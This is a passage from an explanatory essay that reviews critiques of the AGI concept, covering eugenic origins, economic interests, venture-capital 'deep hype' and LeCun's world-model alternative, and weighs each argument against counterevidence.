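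Unpleasant origins also don't make an idea wrong. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were committed eugenicists, and scientists of every kind still use correlation. Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on history. They say engineers can't test a system for safety when nobody has said what it is for, and they prefer narrow systems with a defined purpose. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues took their testing example from Gebru and Torres.

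### The charge that AGI covers for economic interests

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) focuses more on money and politics. Alex Hanna is a sociologist at Gebru's institute, and Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. They call claims about AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". In their view, executives promise abundance to collect billions in investment and public spending while avoiding responsibility for existing problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said that society needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to "crash wages" and make goods almost free.

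Hanna and Bender also say that definitions of AGI mostly serve the financial interests of whoever writes them. Their best example is the reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to $100 billion in profit.

One reply is that people can profit from a claim and still believe it. Before they had a product, OpenAI's founders wrote privately about building AGI, and some researchers who fear AGI have given up shares or pay. A related charge is that companies stress extreme outcomes to make their work look important and to distract from present harms. AAAI questions this in its chapter on ethics and safety, saying "one can reasonably wonder" whether companies benefit from a story in which their technology ends humanity. It also accepts that talk of inevitability can discourage any effective response.

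Hanna and Bender exaggerate when they say that many people focused on AGI want to abandon all other useful research. DeepMind built AlphaFold while pursuing AGI. They also treat the idea that chatbots do important work as part of the myth, which has become harder to defend as paying customers have multiplied. But their political question, who owns the technology and who loses wages, matters even more if the technology works. A large majority in AAAI's survey favored public ownership, which suggests that many mainstream researchers share the worry.

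### The charge that AGI is "deep hype"

Belsunces Gonçalves attributes the appeal of AGI to how venture capital works. Investors in new companies accept years of losses for a small chance of enormous returns, so a technology that might do anything suits them. Ordinary hype is about a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. What he calls deep hype is about a transformation of civilisation at no fixed date, so nothing clearly counts as disappointment.

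He thinks vagueness is useful in practice. A narrow medical product such as insulin either works or doesn't, and failure is hard to recover from. A general promise attracts investors who want different things and lets a company change direction without admitting defeat. He finds nine kinds of uncertainty around AGI. Four are about the technology itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five are about its possible effects on government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. Fiction makes these uncertainties easier to grasp through scenarios and metaphors, which people take more seriously because they come from scientists and engineers. Investors' money then pays for data centres, which make the next promise look more solid.

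This explains well why the vagueness has lasted despite researchers' complaints. As he says, ambiguity hurts science but helps markets. However, he relies on selected statements by prominent people and doesn't test his account against others. In one example he also reverses the order of events, placing a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models six days after a US Senate hearing held that May.

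Venture capital doesn't explain several of the main cases either. Google has paid for DeepMind out of its own profits since 2014, a trading firm paid for DeepSeek until 2026, and the Chinese state supports Zhu's institute. Some of the promises can also be checked. Belsunces Gonçalves himself cites Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. He describes AGI hype as "often without delivering tangible progress". That claim was hard to sustain by late 2026, when OpenAI was earning tens of billions of dollars a year from its models. Revenue doesn't prove that AGI is near, though, and the high valuations still depend partly on the belief that it is.

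### Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants to build machines that match and eventually surpass people. But he rejects the term AGI because, as he argued with Goldfeder and colleagues, human intelligence is itself specialised, and he has generally preferred "advanced machine intelligence". He also rejects the dominant method, large language models, and did so for years as chief AI scientist of Meta while the company was building them.

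In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed that a machine should learn a model of how the world works and use it to plan. If s is the current situation and a is an action, the model predicts the next situation,

s′ = f(s, a),

and the machine imagines several sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted results have the lowest cost. The cost is a number that measures how bad a situation is for the machine's aims. The model makes its predictions in abstract terms. Given a cup falling off a table, it should predict that the cup will break, without trying to work out where every piece will land.

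LeCun argues that text alone can't lead to human-level intelligence, because most of what a child learns about the world never gets written down. He supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A large language model gets about the same amount from text that would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

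The comparison isn't decisive, because the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing from them. Language models have since done many things that seemed to need experience of the world, though this doesn't show that they learn as efficiently as a child.

At the end of 2025, LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build the kind of AI systems he favors. Investors backed it, so at least some of them will fund work on human-level machines that isn't called "AGI".
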